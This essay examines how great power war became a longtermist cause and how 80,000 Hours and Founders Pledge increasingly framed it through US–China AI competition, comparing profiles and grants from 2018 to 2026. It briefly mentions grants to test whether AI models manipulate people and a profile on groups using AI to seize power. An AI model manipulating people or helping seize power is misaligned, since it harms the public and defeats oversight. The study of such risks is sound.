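# Great power war as a longtermist cause and its merger with US–China AI competition

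## What great power war is and why longtermists took it up

Great power war is direct armed conflict between great powers, the states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. Today that means the United States and China, usually Russia as well, and sometimes India. Governments employ thousands of people to prevent such wars, and historians and political scientists have long studied their causes. Around 2018, a much smaller group, longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, began to ask whether a war between great powers could permanently damage humanity's prospects. They also asked whether devoting a career or a donation to preventing one would do more good than the alternatives. Since 2023 they have increasingly based their arguments for the cause on artificial intelligence (AI), especially the competition between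 the United States and China to build it.

### Which states, and how large a war

The definition above comes from Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, written for donors, which applies it to the United States, China and potentially India and Russia. Stephen Clare uses the same four countries in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, written for people choosing careers. He concedes that there is no standard list, and leaves out Japan, Brazil, Pakistan and the European states for practical reasons. Tse (2018) gave the talk *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* at a London conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. He used the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. His list excludes India, so it would not count a war between China and India as a great power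 war, while Clare's would.

The threshold of violence matters even more than the list. Clare counts any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of his four states on each side. He uses the political scientist Jack Levy's count of past wars, but Levy also has a far stricter category, the "general war", which must involve two-thirds of the great powers and cause more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. In a population of one billion, that is more than a million dead soldiers. A border war in the Himalayas could meet Clare's threshold and still fall far short of Levy's.

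Applying even the low threshold takes some judgement. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for nearly three years from 1950, yet Clare describes the whole period since 1945 as one of great power peace. That description is correct only if China was not yet a great power in 1950. Any probability of "great power war" means little unless the threshold is stated with it.

### Why longtermists might have ignored war

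Longtermists inherited a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Maheshwari retells in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the step from 99 percent to 100 is a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99. Survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might live on for a very long time, but extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

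An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples in which people survive: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that humans remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and never loses power. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, uses the wider term "global catastrophe" for serious damage to human well-being across the world, which may or may not end in extinction.

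No recorded war has come close to being an existential catastrophe. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, roughly 3 percent of the world's population, and a war would have to kill more than a hundred times as many to cause human extinction. Someone who ranks problems by the permanent damage they could do therefore has an obvious reason to work on engineered pathogens or AI rather than on preventing war.

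### War as a risk factor

The idea of a risk factor brought war back into consideration. A risk factor raises the chance of several catastrophes, whether or not it is one itself. Tse compared it to tobacco. Doctors record a smoker's death as lung cancer or heart disease, but anyone trying to reduce deaths would be foolish to study each disease and ignore smoking. Similarly, conflict between great powers could lead to extinction along several paths. Tse's examples were a nuclear winter followed by mass starvation, and a race to develop advanced AI in which competitors sacrifice safety research to move faster.

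Ord made the idea more exact in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He explained his test in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the time of the book's release. He imagined a button that guarantees no great power war over the coming century, and asked how much of the total existential risk would disappear if someone pressed it. He guessed about a tenth. He put the total risk at one in six, so war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points. In the book, he judged this larger than most of the specific risks he had examined and larger than all natural risks combined.

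Ord's figure of one tenth is a judgement with no model behind it, and it covers more than fighting. He gave the Cold War as a "cold example" of the wars he meant, and he expected the benefit of avoiding them to come from better cooperation and building fewer weapons. Treating his figure as the risk from fighting alone would overstate what a ceasefire or a peace treaty could achieve.

He was partly trying to correct a prejudice. He said effective altruists would welcome someone working on asteroid defence as one of their own but might see someone easing tensions between China and America as an outsider, even though the asteroid risk is far below 1 percent a century.

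Ord cautioned that the shares of risk overlap, so they need not add up to one. Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove less risk if great power war had already been abolished. The same applies to war and AI if part of the danger from AI comes from rivalry between states. This problem came up in the comments on *How bad could a war get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter was thinking of the risk from war after subtracting AI, biological and nuclear risk, which had their own 80,000 Hours profiles. Another replied that conventional war is hard to separate from war with weapons of mass destruction, because anything that improved relations between the United States and China would affect both.

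The other caution was that people could apply the concept too broadly. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* also defines the opposite, a security factor, which lowers the chance of existential catastrophe. Better education might be one, as might many other good things. Ord feared that people would use the concept to justify generic work on popular causes, and that the movement would lose its focus on neglected dangers.

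### Three routes to a damaged future

Clare sets out three ways in which great power conflict could affect the long-run future. One is through tension between rivals, which even without war speeds up the development of dangerous technology and makes cooperation harder. Between 1950 and 1986 the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 to more than 64,000, though the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Tension also disrupts talks on unrelated subjects, as when China walked out of climate negotiations with the United States in 2022 in protest over Taiwan. With AI, the worry is that governments that fear each other will neglect safety to get the technology sooner.

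War could also be the catastrophe itself if it escalated to nuclear, biological or autonomous weapons on an unprecedented scale, though the evidence for this is thin. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a later update to his book, Ord says that for the arsenals of the time there was no known scientific pathway from all-out nuclear war to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. He also expected the arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot. In the more plausible version, the war leaves survivors without working industry or health systems, and a pandemic or some other disaster then causes extinction or permanent collapse.

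A war on the scale of 1939–45 could also change the balance of power and reshape international institutions, even if it never threatened humanity's survival. Clare's bad case is an authoritarian victor that uses digital surveillance to make its rule permanent. But he admits that the effects can also be good, since a wave of democratisation and institutions with liberal values followed the Allied victory in the Second World War. Because this argument depends on predicting who would win, Clare puts more weight on the effects that are bad whoever wins.

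The 2021 Founders Pledge report divided the risk into five pathways: failures of global cooperation, technological disaster, nuclear war, totalitarian lock-in, and war followed by a further disaster. In its model, most of the risk came from failures of cooperation and from emerging technologies such as advanced AI. The report and Tse's talk both relied on concerns about AI to make the case for the cause before 2023.

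### How a vast problem can rank below a smaller one

A large risk does not by itself make a good career or a good grant. 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, a test it took over from the funder Coefficient Giving. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the method, writes the factors out as ratios, here with the last denominator filled in:

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
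- solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person (or dollar)

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done by one extra person.

Two invented problems show how the ranking can flip. Solving the large one would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Ten thousand people already work on it, and doubling their number would solve 0.1 percent of it. Solving the small one would cut the risk by a tenth of a point, but only a hundred people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 1 percent of it. Either doubling would cut the risk by 0.001 of a percentage point, but the small problem needs a hundred new people to achieve this rather than ten thousand, so each of them does a hundred times as much good.

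80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses ageing as a real example. Ageing is behind almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and few institutes work on its underlying causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to solve, which counts heavily against it. Great power war does worse than ageing on neglectedness. Clare finds it hard to solve too, and much less neglected than some of 80,000 Hours' other top problems.

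*Against neglectedness* argues that the method gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours concedes part of this, saying that neglect is a good sign only when other people are ignoring a problem for bad reasons. It also notes that well-chosen narrow problems tend to beat broad ones in its own test. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", although malaria is part of global health. By the same logic, "US–China coordination on AI" could outscore "great power war" even if only the label had changed.

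### Who advises, who pays, and Track II dialogue

80,000 Hours gives free career advice and publishes problem profiles, articles that each assess one global problem. In April 2025 it decided to concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds, including on nuclear weapons and AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder close to effective altruism. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

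Two older foundations funded peace work long before the term "longtermism" existed. Carnegie Corporation of New York, founded in 1911, makes grants on international peace and nuclear security. It is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The MacArthur Foundation, by Ord's account, supplied about 45 percent of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction before it withdrew from the field.

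Such donors can fund Track II dialogue, which brings together experts and former officials of rival states for unofficial talks. Track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials. The participants cannot bind their governments, so they can try out ideas and explain how their own side sees a dispute without making a concession. These meetings are most useful when official channels have closed, and they have occasionally influenced formal agreements. 80,000 Hours credits them with contributing to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Founders Pledge considered them highly neglected. The talks can cover any subject, including Taiwan, nuclear alert levels and AI, so one can infer a good deal about a funder's aims from the subject it chooses.

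### Reframed, absorbed or displaced

How far has great power war merged with AI competition as a cause? Do the reasons for the merger hold? What has peace and diplomacy work gained or lost by it? The presence of AI in an argument is weak evidence of a merger, since Tse was already including AI in the argument in 2018. A better test is to remove every passage about AI from a profile or grant description and see how much of a case remains.

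The mildest form of merger is reframing, in which great power war remains a separate cause but its advocates give AI as the main reason to care about it. An adviser would still list war as a separate problem, and a funder would still support work that doesn't involve AI, such as crisis hotlines.

Absorption goes further, because work on great power war now counts only as AI work. A funder might receive two similar proposals, one for a dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI safety and the other for a dialogue on Taiwan. If it funds the AI dialogue and rejects the Taiwan one as outside its remit, it has absorbed the cause, even if its website still lists great power war as a separate cause.

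Displacement means that the money and the people leave. Published arguments cannot show this, since an organisation can keep a profile online long after its staff have moved on. The evidence has to come from grant records and careers that show both that the resources left and where they went. MacArthur's withdrawal hurt the nuclear field badly, but it would count as displacement by AI only if that money, or the experts who lost their funding, had moved into AI work.

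## What the career profiles and cause reports said, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2026, longtermists published about half a dozen documents that made or revised the case for working on great power war. Most came from 80,000 Hours and Founders Pledge, and Stephen Clare wrote the main one at each. Over those years AI went from one example among several to part of the official reason for caring about war, but the advice on what to do about war changed much less.

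### The case before 2023

In his 2018 talk in London, Tse proposed great power war as a candidate for "Cause X". The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, used this term for a moral problem that nobody has discovered yet. Tse acknowledged that war didn't really fit that definition. He meant that effective altruists already knew about it but had given it a low priority for bad reasons.

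AI took up a small part of the talk. Tse began by asking whether the peace since 1945 would last. The psychologist Steven Pinker expects great power war to stay rare, but the statistician Nassim Taleb thinks a war with ten million casualties comes about once a century, so seventy quiet years could simply be the gap between two of them. Tse thought scholars and governments were neglecting work on emerging technologies. States might compete for minerals on asteroids or build weapons with molecular nanotechnology. One country might harm its neighbours by deliberately altering the climate, or start a gene-editing programme that frightened its rivals. He used the AI race only as an example of a coordination failure. When he listed the neglected areas again at the end, he named nanotechnology, gene editing and space mining, but not AI. His final recommendation, that people should do a lot more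 research, did not depend on the AI example.

In June 2020, 80,000 Hours put great power conflict first in a list of more than a dozen "potential highest priorities", problems that might turn out to be as pressing as the ones it already recommended. It argued that a war between powers such as the United States, Russia and China could kill billions of people, and that mistrust between them makes it harder to agree on arms control or use new technologies safely. It wanted research into preventing the most dangerous conflicts, since existing peacebuilding doesn't always aim at those. The entry doesn't mention AI. 80,000 Hours had compiled the list from its own ideas and the suggestions of six advisers, and admitted that it hadn't investigated the listed problems enough to know how pressing they were. Many of its advisers guessed that 5 to 20 percent of the movement's resources should go to unfamiliar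 problems like these, and 80,000 Hours thought the actual share was well below that.

The Founders Pledge report of 2021 used a model that traced most of the risk to failed cooperation and emerging technologies, which counts against any account in which AI entered the cause only after 2023. Clare put the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War at about one in three over the next hundred years, but he based his advice to donors on the model. He steered them towards research and diplomacy on emerging technologies because nuclear work was fairly well funded by comparison. He also favoured projects that were unlikely to backfire, since attempts to influence relations between great powers can do harm. The report depends more on AI than Tse's talk does, though its argument about cooperation would hold without AI because it also covers problems like climate change.

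The next year, in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Clare (2022) called his report "a bit out of date" and said he still wasn't sure what anyone should do about the problem. He had found a few interesting approaches but couldn't say how effective funding them would be.

Up to this point, 80,000 Hours, Founders Pledge and Tse had mostly written about how rivalry between states makes AI more dangerous. The idea that AI could itself cause a war was also circulating by then. *Great Power Conflict*, a 2021 EA Forum post, describes a scenario in which an imaginary power attacks its rival because it expects the rival to become much stronger soon. 80,000 Hours added a similar argument to its profile about four years later.

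Founders Pledge shifted its attention from war to technology in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, which dates from 2022 or later because it cites MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill wrote that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Founders Pledge examined this claim by tracing seven effects of competition over technology, which it grouped by whether they make war more likely, make accidents more likely or spread dangerous technologies. It was unsure how large the effects were and, for some of them, whether they raised or lowered the risk. The introduction is about transformative technologies in general and mentions AI safety only as an example of narrower work, so the new focus was technology as a whole rather than AI. Founders Pledge's biggest worry was still that states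 have strong reasons to compete and it isn't clear how much a donor can do about that.

### The 2023 and 2026 profiles side by side

80,000 Hours published Clare's profile of great power conflict in mid-2023 and later revised it, almost certainly in 2025. One footnote calls Joe Biden a former president, so it was written after he left office on 20 January 2025, and a copy from late December 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Great power war*, already has the new passages on AI. A footnote about the statistics of war still refers readers to footnote 32 for detail that is now in footnote 33, because the revision added a footnote earlier in the text, probably the one that quotes Xi Jinping, Biden and Donald Trump on AI.

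| | Mid-2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "Recommended", but less pressing than the highest priorities | "Recommended", and among the top problems "as humanity develops advanced AI systems" |
| Routes to war in the summary | Accidents, misunderstandings, and leaders who prefer fighting to negotiating | The same, plus upheaval from rapidly advancing AI |
| Section on an AI race as a cause of conflict | No | Yes |
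| Chance of a great power war in roughly 30 years (at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year) | About one in three | About one in three |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from war in the next century | 0.05 to 2 percent | 0.05 to 2 percent |
| Recommended lines of work | Risky bilateral relationships; crisis management; research on foreign policy; international control of dangerous weapons; national control of them | The same five |
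| Date of the main forecasts | March and June 2023 | March and June 2023 |

In the new section, 80,000 Hours argues that a government might strike first, or race ahead recklessly, if it expected a rival to gain a large economic or military advantage from AI. It cites American export controls on AI chips as a sign that AI is already causing tension. It adds that escalation is far from certain and that the two countries could still reach agreements that benefit both.

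In the new rating, 80,000 Hours brought in AI and dropped the 2023 rating's warning that war was less pressing than the highest priorities, mainly because it was less neglected and harder to solve. The profile still gives both reasons. It also still includes Clare's guess that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than doing the same for a specific risk such as a biological catastrophe. Someone who reads only the rating will therefore be more encouraged than someone who reads the whole profile.

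If advanced AI makes a great power war more likely, as the revised profile suggests, the estimate of one in three should presumably have gone up. It stayed the same, and the simplest explanation is that nobody recalculated it. Clare's more exact forecast covers the period up to 2050, which is now three years closer, so keeping the same figure implies a slightly higher risk per year, though nothing in the text suggests that anyone intended this.

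In 2023 the range of 0.05 to 2 percent was for an existential catastrophe "due to war". The revised summary says "directly due to war", which makes clear that the range excludes indirect harm, such as a breakdown in cooperation that leads someone to release a dangerous AI system by accident. The summary therefore gives no estimate for this indirect risk, which is one of the main reasons for connecting war with AI.

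Other parts of the profile are also out of date. It gives one million people killed or wounded in Ukraine in one passage and "hundreds of thousands of casualties" in another. More importantly, its comparison of how neglected war and AI are relies on old figures. Clare estimated very roughly that 13,000 people work on the aspects of great power war that matter most here, counting only those in the American government, think tanks and universities, while only about 400 work on existential risks from AI. But 80,000 Hours now says on its list of problems that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing risks from AI. That is only an upper limit, and it may not cover exactly the same group as the estimate of 400. But if the true number is several thousand, most of the thirtyfold gap disappears, and with it part of the reason for ranking war below AI.

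The advice changed less than the argument did. In the 2026 profile, 80,000 Hours suggests that people working on US–China relations might focus on AI policy and on reducing the incentives for an arms race. Most of its other suggestions do not depend on AGI. They include learning Mandarin, improving crisis hotlines, studying sanctions or the disputes in the South China Sea, and looking for ways to prevent false nuclear alarms. The most AI-specific advice, that the world badly needs experts who understand both geopolitics and AI risk, had already appeared in the same words in 2023.

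80,000 Hours has also kept adding material that isn't about AI. After December 2025 it added four more podcast episodes to the profile's reading list. One was about AI in warfare and another about an economy run by robots, but the other two covered a ceasefire in Ukraine and the decline of American hegemony. Without its sentences on AI, the 2026 profile would still contain most of its case for working on war and all five lines of work, which fits a fairly light reframing.

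### The turn to AGI and the objections to it

80,000 Hours itself changed more than the profile did. In April 2025, it published *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were in place. It also said it didn't have enough staff to cover AI safety well and wanted to fix that first. It has since softened the date to "within the next decade", and now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

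Under the announcement, old articles on other causes would stay online but might get less promotion. The job board would still list roles unrelated to AI, but more selectively. 80,000 Hours would do little or no research on careers outside AI, and readers could safely assume that it wouldn't publish new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. It accepted that this would leave other causes more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a career service for nuclear security.

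When choosing projects, the staff of 80,000 Hours would ask how much each one improved the chances of a good outcome from AI, even if it was not about AI. This nearly absorbs the war cause into AI, since staff would have to justify a new project on war by its effect on AI. The rule is broad, though, and a better hotline between Washington and Beijing might pass if it reduced the pressure to race, even if nobody ever used it to discuss AI. That argument would be harder to make for work on the border dispute between China and India, which the profile treats as one of the three most worrying conflicts.

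80,000 Hours also posted the announcement on the EA Forum, where a commenter called Rocky objected. Rocky was enthusiastic about the new work but wanted a sister organisation to do it under another name, so that 80,000 Hours could keep advising people on many causes. It had spent thirteen years building its advice, reputation and search rankings, which smaller projects couldn't quickly replace. Rocky also argued that the shift might be a mistake even for someone who cared mainly about AI. If transformative AI was five years away, people who had spent their careers reducing nuclear risks needed to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecasts about AGI.

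80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, which didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was. It agreed that nuclear and biological risks remained very important, and said it had updated its material on both the year before. Work on them would still be in scope if they played a key role in the risks of a world with rapidly advancing AI. It accepted that the shift carried risks for the wider movement, but thought Rocky had overestimated the harm. It said the career guide would remain and that it had been open for years about ranking AI first. Another commenter similarly said that years earlier the organisation had largely narrowed its focus to global catastrophic risks and the long-term future.

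The reply deals with only part of Rocky's objection. Rocky wanted someone to keep advising people who don't accept short timelines, but 80,000 Hours mostly offered them articles it had already written. It has since said that its views on problems unrelated to AI probably won't stay current. Rocky and 80,000 Hours discussed nuclear weapons, pandemics and animals, but neither mentioned great power war.

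### Nuclear weapons and the 2026 ranking

Two months later, on 26 June 2025, 80,000 Hours published *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), which stopped listing nuclear weapons separately and made them part of great power conflict. 80,000 Hours explained that nuclear risks are a major component of the most worrying great power wars. That is true, but it doesn't follow that great power wars account for most of the nuclear risk. Clare guesses in the profile that perhaps half of the existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from escalation in a major conflict. The other half doesn't clearly fit under the new heading. Neither does a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, since Pakistan isn't on his list of great powers.

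This change counts against the idea that AI was absorbing the cause, because it gave great power conflict a large subject with its own history and experts that doesn't depend on AI. By contrast, another problem on 80,000 Hours' 2020 list did become focused on AI. The list had included the "risks of stable totalitarianism", and 80,000 Hours worried that a world government or new technologies for surveillance and life extension could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. In 2025 it replaced this entry with a new profile on how small groups could use AI to seize power. The great power conflict profile gained some passages about AI but kept its name and most of its text.

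Great power conflict also kept a fairly high rank. In January 2026, Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reprinted the 80,000 Hours list with numbers. Great power conflict was fifth, behind power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics and a group of "emerging challenges". By mid-year it was fourth of the seven "core problems" on the 80,000 Hours website's menu, but only because 80,000 Hours had moved the emerging challenges, most of which concern AI, into their own group.

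The short description on the list doesn't mention AI either, and great power conflict is the highest-ranked core problem for which that is true. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons to care about it. In the worst case a war could kill billions, and rivalry speeds up arms races that could get out of control. Farther down the page, 80,000 Hours says it is "no longer actively investigating" issues unrelated to the transformative effects of advanced AI, but doesn't say whether this applies to war. The new rating suggests that war counts as an AI-related problem and still gets attention. However, the forecasts date from 2023, which suggests that 80,000 Hours has stopped investigating the parts of the subject unrelated to AI.

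A high rank is also weak evidence of how much work 80,000 Hours does on a cause. It cautions that the way it divides its time doesn't exactly match its ranking, and that on many topics a team of its size can do little more than write an article or two. War could stay in fourth or fifth place for years without anyone there working on it. The profiles and lists are good evidence of how 80,000 Hours argues for the cause and ranks it, but finding out where money and people went requires data on grants, jobs and careers.

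### War in MacAskill's plan for the movement

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urged the effective altruism movement to take on the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well, and to look well beyond AI safety in doing so. The sixteen causes he suggested include the character and welfare of AI systems, AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, the governance of space, and familiar causes such as global health and factory farming. They do not include great power war or nuclear weapons.

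MacAskill called the menu illustrative, so leaving war out doesn't prove that he had changed his mind since *What We Owe the Future*. He could also have counted war as part of another item, such as AI safety. But war is also missing from the essay's second list, which gives the causes that made up most of the movement's existing menu: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and "meta" work such as building the movement itself. In 2020, 80,000 Hours had already put great power conflict among the issues in which effective altruists had not historically been much involved. It probably never became one of their main causes. If so, AI can't have displaced it as a main cause, though AI may have kept it from becoming one.

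## Where the grants and the people went

The most detailed grant records come from the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which Founders Pledge runs and anyone can give to. At launch, Founders Pledge said the fund would build on its research into great power conflict and called international security "a current specialty". In 2025 the fund's stated strategy was still to defuse great power competition, but more than half of its grant money went to projects about AI.

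### Ten grants in 2025

Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* describes ten grants worth $1.68 million. Sorting them by main subject takes some judgement.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has started | Nuclear |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | A new dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts | Nuclear |
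| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | A dialogue on AI governance between the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | AI |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China dialogues on advanced AI, and on AI and biosecurity | AI |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Expertise on AI and biosecurity for the American government | AI |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Plans for US–China dialogues on AGI and still more capable AI | AI |
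| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Lessons on AI for arms control negotiators | AI |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI | AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings for officials on US–China talks about AI | AI |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Backchannels between nuclear-armed rivals | Nuclear |

The seven AI grants total about $990,000 (59 percent of the money), and the three nuclear grants total about $690,000 (41 percent).

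Some of these grants could be classified differently. The one to the Institute for Progress is as much about biosecurity as about AI, and the Arms Control Negotiation Academy would train negotiators even if AI didn't exist. Moving both out of the AI group cuts its share to 44 percent. But the biggest nuclear grant, for research on ending a nuclear war, also covers the possible effects of AI agents and AI-assisted negotiation. Counting it as an AI grant would raise the AI share to 83 percent. That seems a stretch, since governments would need to know how to stop a nuclear war even if AI agents didn't exist.

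Six of the ten grants, worth $930,000, paid for dialogues between countries or for work to spread their results, and $640,000 of that was for dialogues about AI. The largest AI dialogue is between the United States and three friendly governments, including Japan's, whose companies make advanced chips or the equipment for producing them. It may well help with AI governance, but these countries are not expected to go to war with each other. Without it, talks between rivals received $390,000 for AI and $290,000 for nuclear weapons, a much more even split.

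Two grants, one for AI journalism and one for expertise on AI and biosecurity in the American government, had little to do with relations between great powers. Together they made up 15 percent of the money.

Founders Pledge still funded work that left AI out in 2025, so AI had not absorbed the cause. However, the non-AI grants were all about nuclear weapons. None of the ten grants was specifically for preventing a conventional war over Taiwan or in the South China Sea, although the Pacific Forum dialogue covers grand strategy and could take up either subject. Inter Mediate's project includes talks between India and China, but it received the smallest grant.

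### Before and after 2025

Founders Pledge had earlier put more of its effort into diplomacy that wasn't about AI. In September 2023, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, its staff advised outside donors on a $200,000 grant for Pacific Forum's US–China nuclear dialogues. In January 2024 they advised on another grant, of about $2.5 million, to the Carnegie Endowment for a project called "Averting Armageddon". The donors funded both directly, so neither appears in the fund's totals. The Carnegie Endowment grant was larger than the fund's total giving in 2025.

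The main new project of 2024 was the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* says current and former policymakers had complained that they could see little of the unofficial dialogues, known as Track 1.5 and Track II, between the United States, Russia and China. Think tanks and peace institutes organise these separately, so several groups may cover one subject while nobody covers another. Founders Pledge designed the Conclave with the US National Academy of Sciences and arranged $429,000 for it. It brings the dialogues' organisers together twice a year to compare notes and divide up the work.

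The Conclave isn't an AI project, though its members can discuss AI like any other risk. Neither is Global Shield, an advocacy group that works to prepare governments for catastrophes of every kind and received $550,000 from the fund and six Founders Pledge members. The third large grant from this period was for work on the dangers of US–China competition over AI. Founders Pledge began this work with the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024 and coordinated $300,000 from the fund and other donors. It worried that the United States would start a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, as a report to Congress had recommended the month before.

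AI's share was 23 percent of those three grants and 59 percent of the 2025 grants. The direction of the change is fairly clear, but these figures probably overstate or understate its size, because *Reducing global risks* gives no amounts for several other projects, including one on nuclear diplomacy and one on AI chips.

It continued in 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million, including $200,000 that came from its community instead of the fund. That is already more than the seven AI grants of 2025. The purposes had changed too:

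- FAR.AI ($500,000) and Apart Research ($200,000) were to test, for the EU's AI regulator, whether AI models manipulate people.
- The EvalEval Coalition ($63,000) was to make the results of AI tests easier to compare.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($100,000) was to defend Britain's AI safety institutions through polling and press work.
- Future Matters ($301,600) was to coordinate about 130 organisations that work on AI policy and biosecurity.

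None of the five 2026 grants pays for talks between rival powers. In 2025 most of the AI money went to dialogues between countries, so one could describe it as peace work on a new subject, but it would be hard to describe the 2026 grants that way. Founders Pledge was writing only about its AI grants, and may have made others on nuclear weapons or diplomacy in the same months, so these figures can't be used to calculate AI's share of its 2026 grantmaking.

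Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* still lists great power conflict and nuclear risk as one of four areas, alongside AI, biosecurity and an experimental portfolio. It unites all four with the idea that cooperation between great powers is "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology". Ord's argument for preventing war had included AI as one danger among several. The program reframes the case by making the safe handling of new technology the main reason for cooperation.

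Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give $1 million to $4 million a year to all backchannel diplomacy involving the United States. If that includes talks about AI, the $930,000 it gave to dialogues in 2025 was between about a quarter and nearly all of the total. In a field that small, one funder's change of interest can decide what many of the meetings are about. The five AI grants Founders Pledge made over six months in early 2026 came to more than the lower estimate of the whole field's annual funding.

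### Why MacArthur left and came back

Nuclear philanthropy is a much bigger field, and its largest recent loss came before the turn to AI. The MacArthur Foundation announced in February 2021, 21 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that it would shift away from its nuclear programme (*$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*). The programme was time-limited from the start, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. MacArthur spent $100 million on it between 2015 and 2020, and then $30 million on final grants up to 2023.

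MacArthur had hoped that by 2025 the world would stop producing material for nuclear weapons and eliminate what it already had. According to *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025), the board decided that this was no longer realistic and chose to leave the field instead of setting new goals. MacArthur was closing other large programmes in the same period. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for its article *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*, that the nuclear field was having the hardest time, partly because it had so few other funders.

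MacArthur later developed an AI programme. The foundation's job advertisement *Director AI Opportunity* describes the programme's subjects as the economy, the workforce and the uses of AI by communities and nonprofits. So even if some of the old nuclear budget went there, it didn't go to the kind of AI work that longtermists fund.

The nuclear field lost about $15 million a year from MacArthur, out of roughly $47 million from all private donors, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022). That is about a third, lower than Ord's figure of 45 percent. Alexandra Toma, who had long worked with peace funders, expected Longview to give about $10 million a year, which would leave the field only $5 million a year short after 2023. She thought this number was misleading because MacArthur gave large, flexible, multi-year grants and some of its grantees had few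 other major funders. She predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible" loss of experts.

The annual totals are harder to read. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, quotes these figures from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants:

| Year | Nuclear grants (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
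| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

Nuclear funding probably fell, but the table's drop of two-thirds in three years is not a reliable measure of how much. The table uses data copied in about 2022, when funders had probably not finished reporting their grants for 2020 and 2021. The high totals for 2017 and 2018 also come from the middle of MacArthur's big programme, and a few large multi-year grants can make one year's total high and the next year's low. Whatever its size, the fall began before 2023, and so before most longtermists started to argue for the cause through AI.

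Foundations had been leaving for decades by then. Persbo and Seyle cite a MacArthur vice president who counted 75 foundations making grants on international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Cold War had ended, some funders thought arms control had stalled, and others doubted that private money had made much difference. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations withdrew in the following decade. Persbo and Seyle both work for PAX sapiens, a peace organisation that now helps fund the field, so they have an interest in more donors joining. But they also blame some of the decline on experts in their own field who failed to adapt.

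The wider field of peace and security also received little foundation money. The *Peace and Security Funding Index*, from Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group, put its share at 1.2 percent of the nearly $33 billion that foundations in the sample gave in 2017, or about $400 million.

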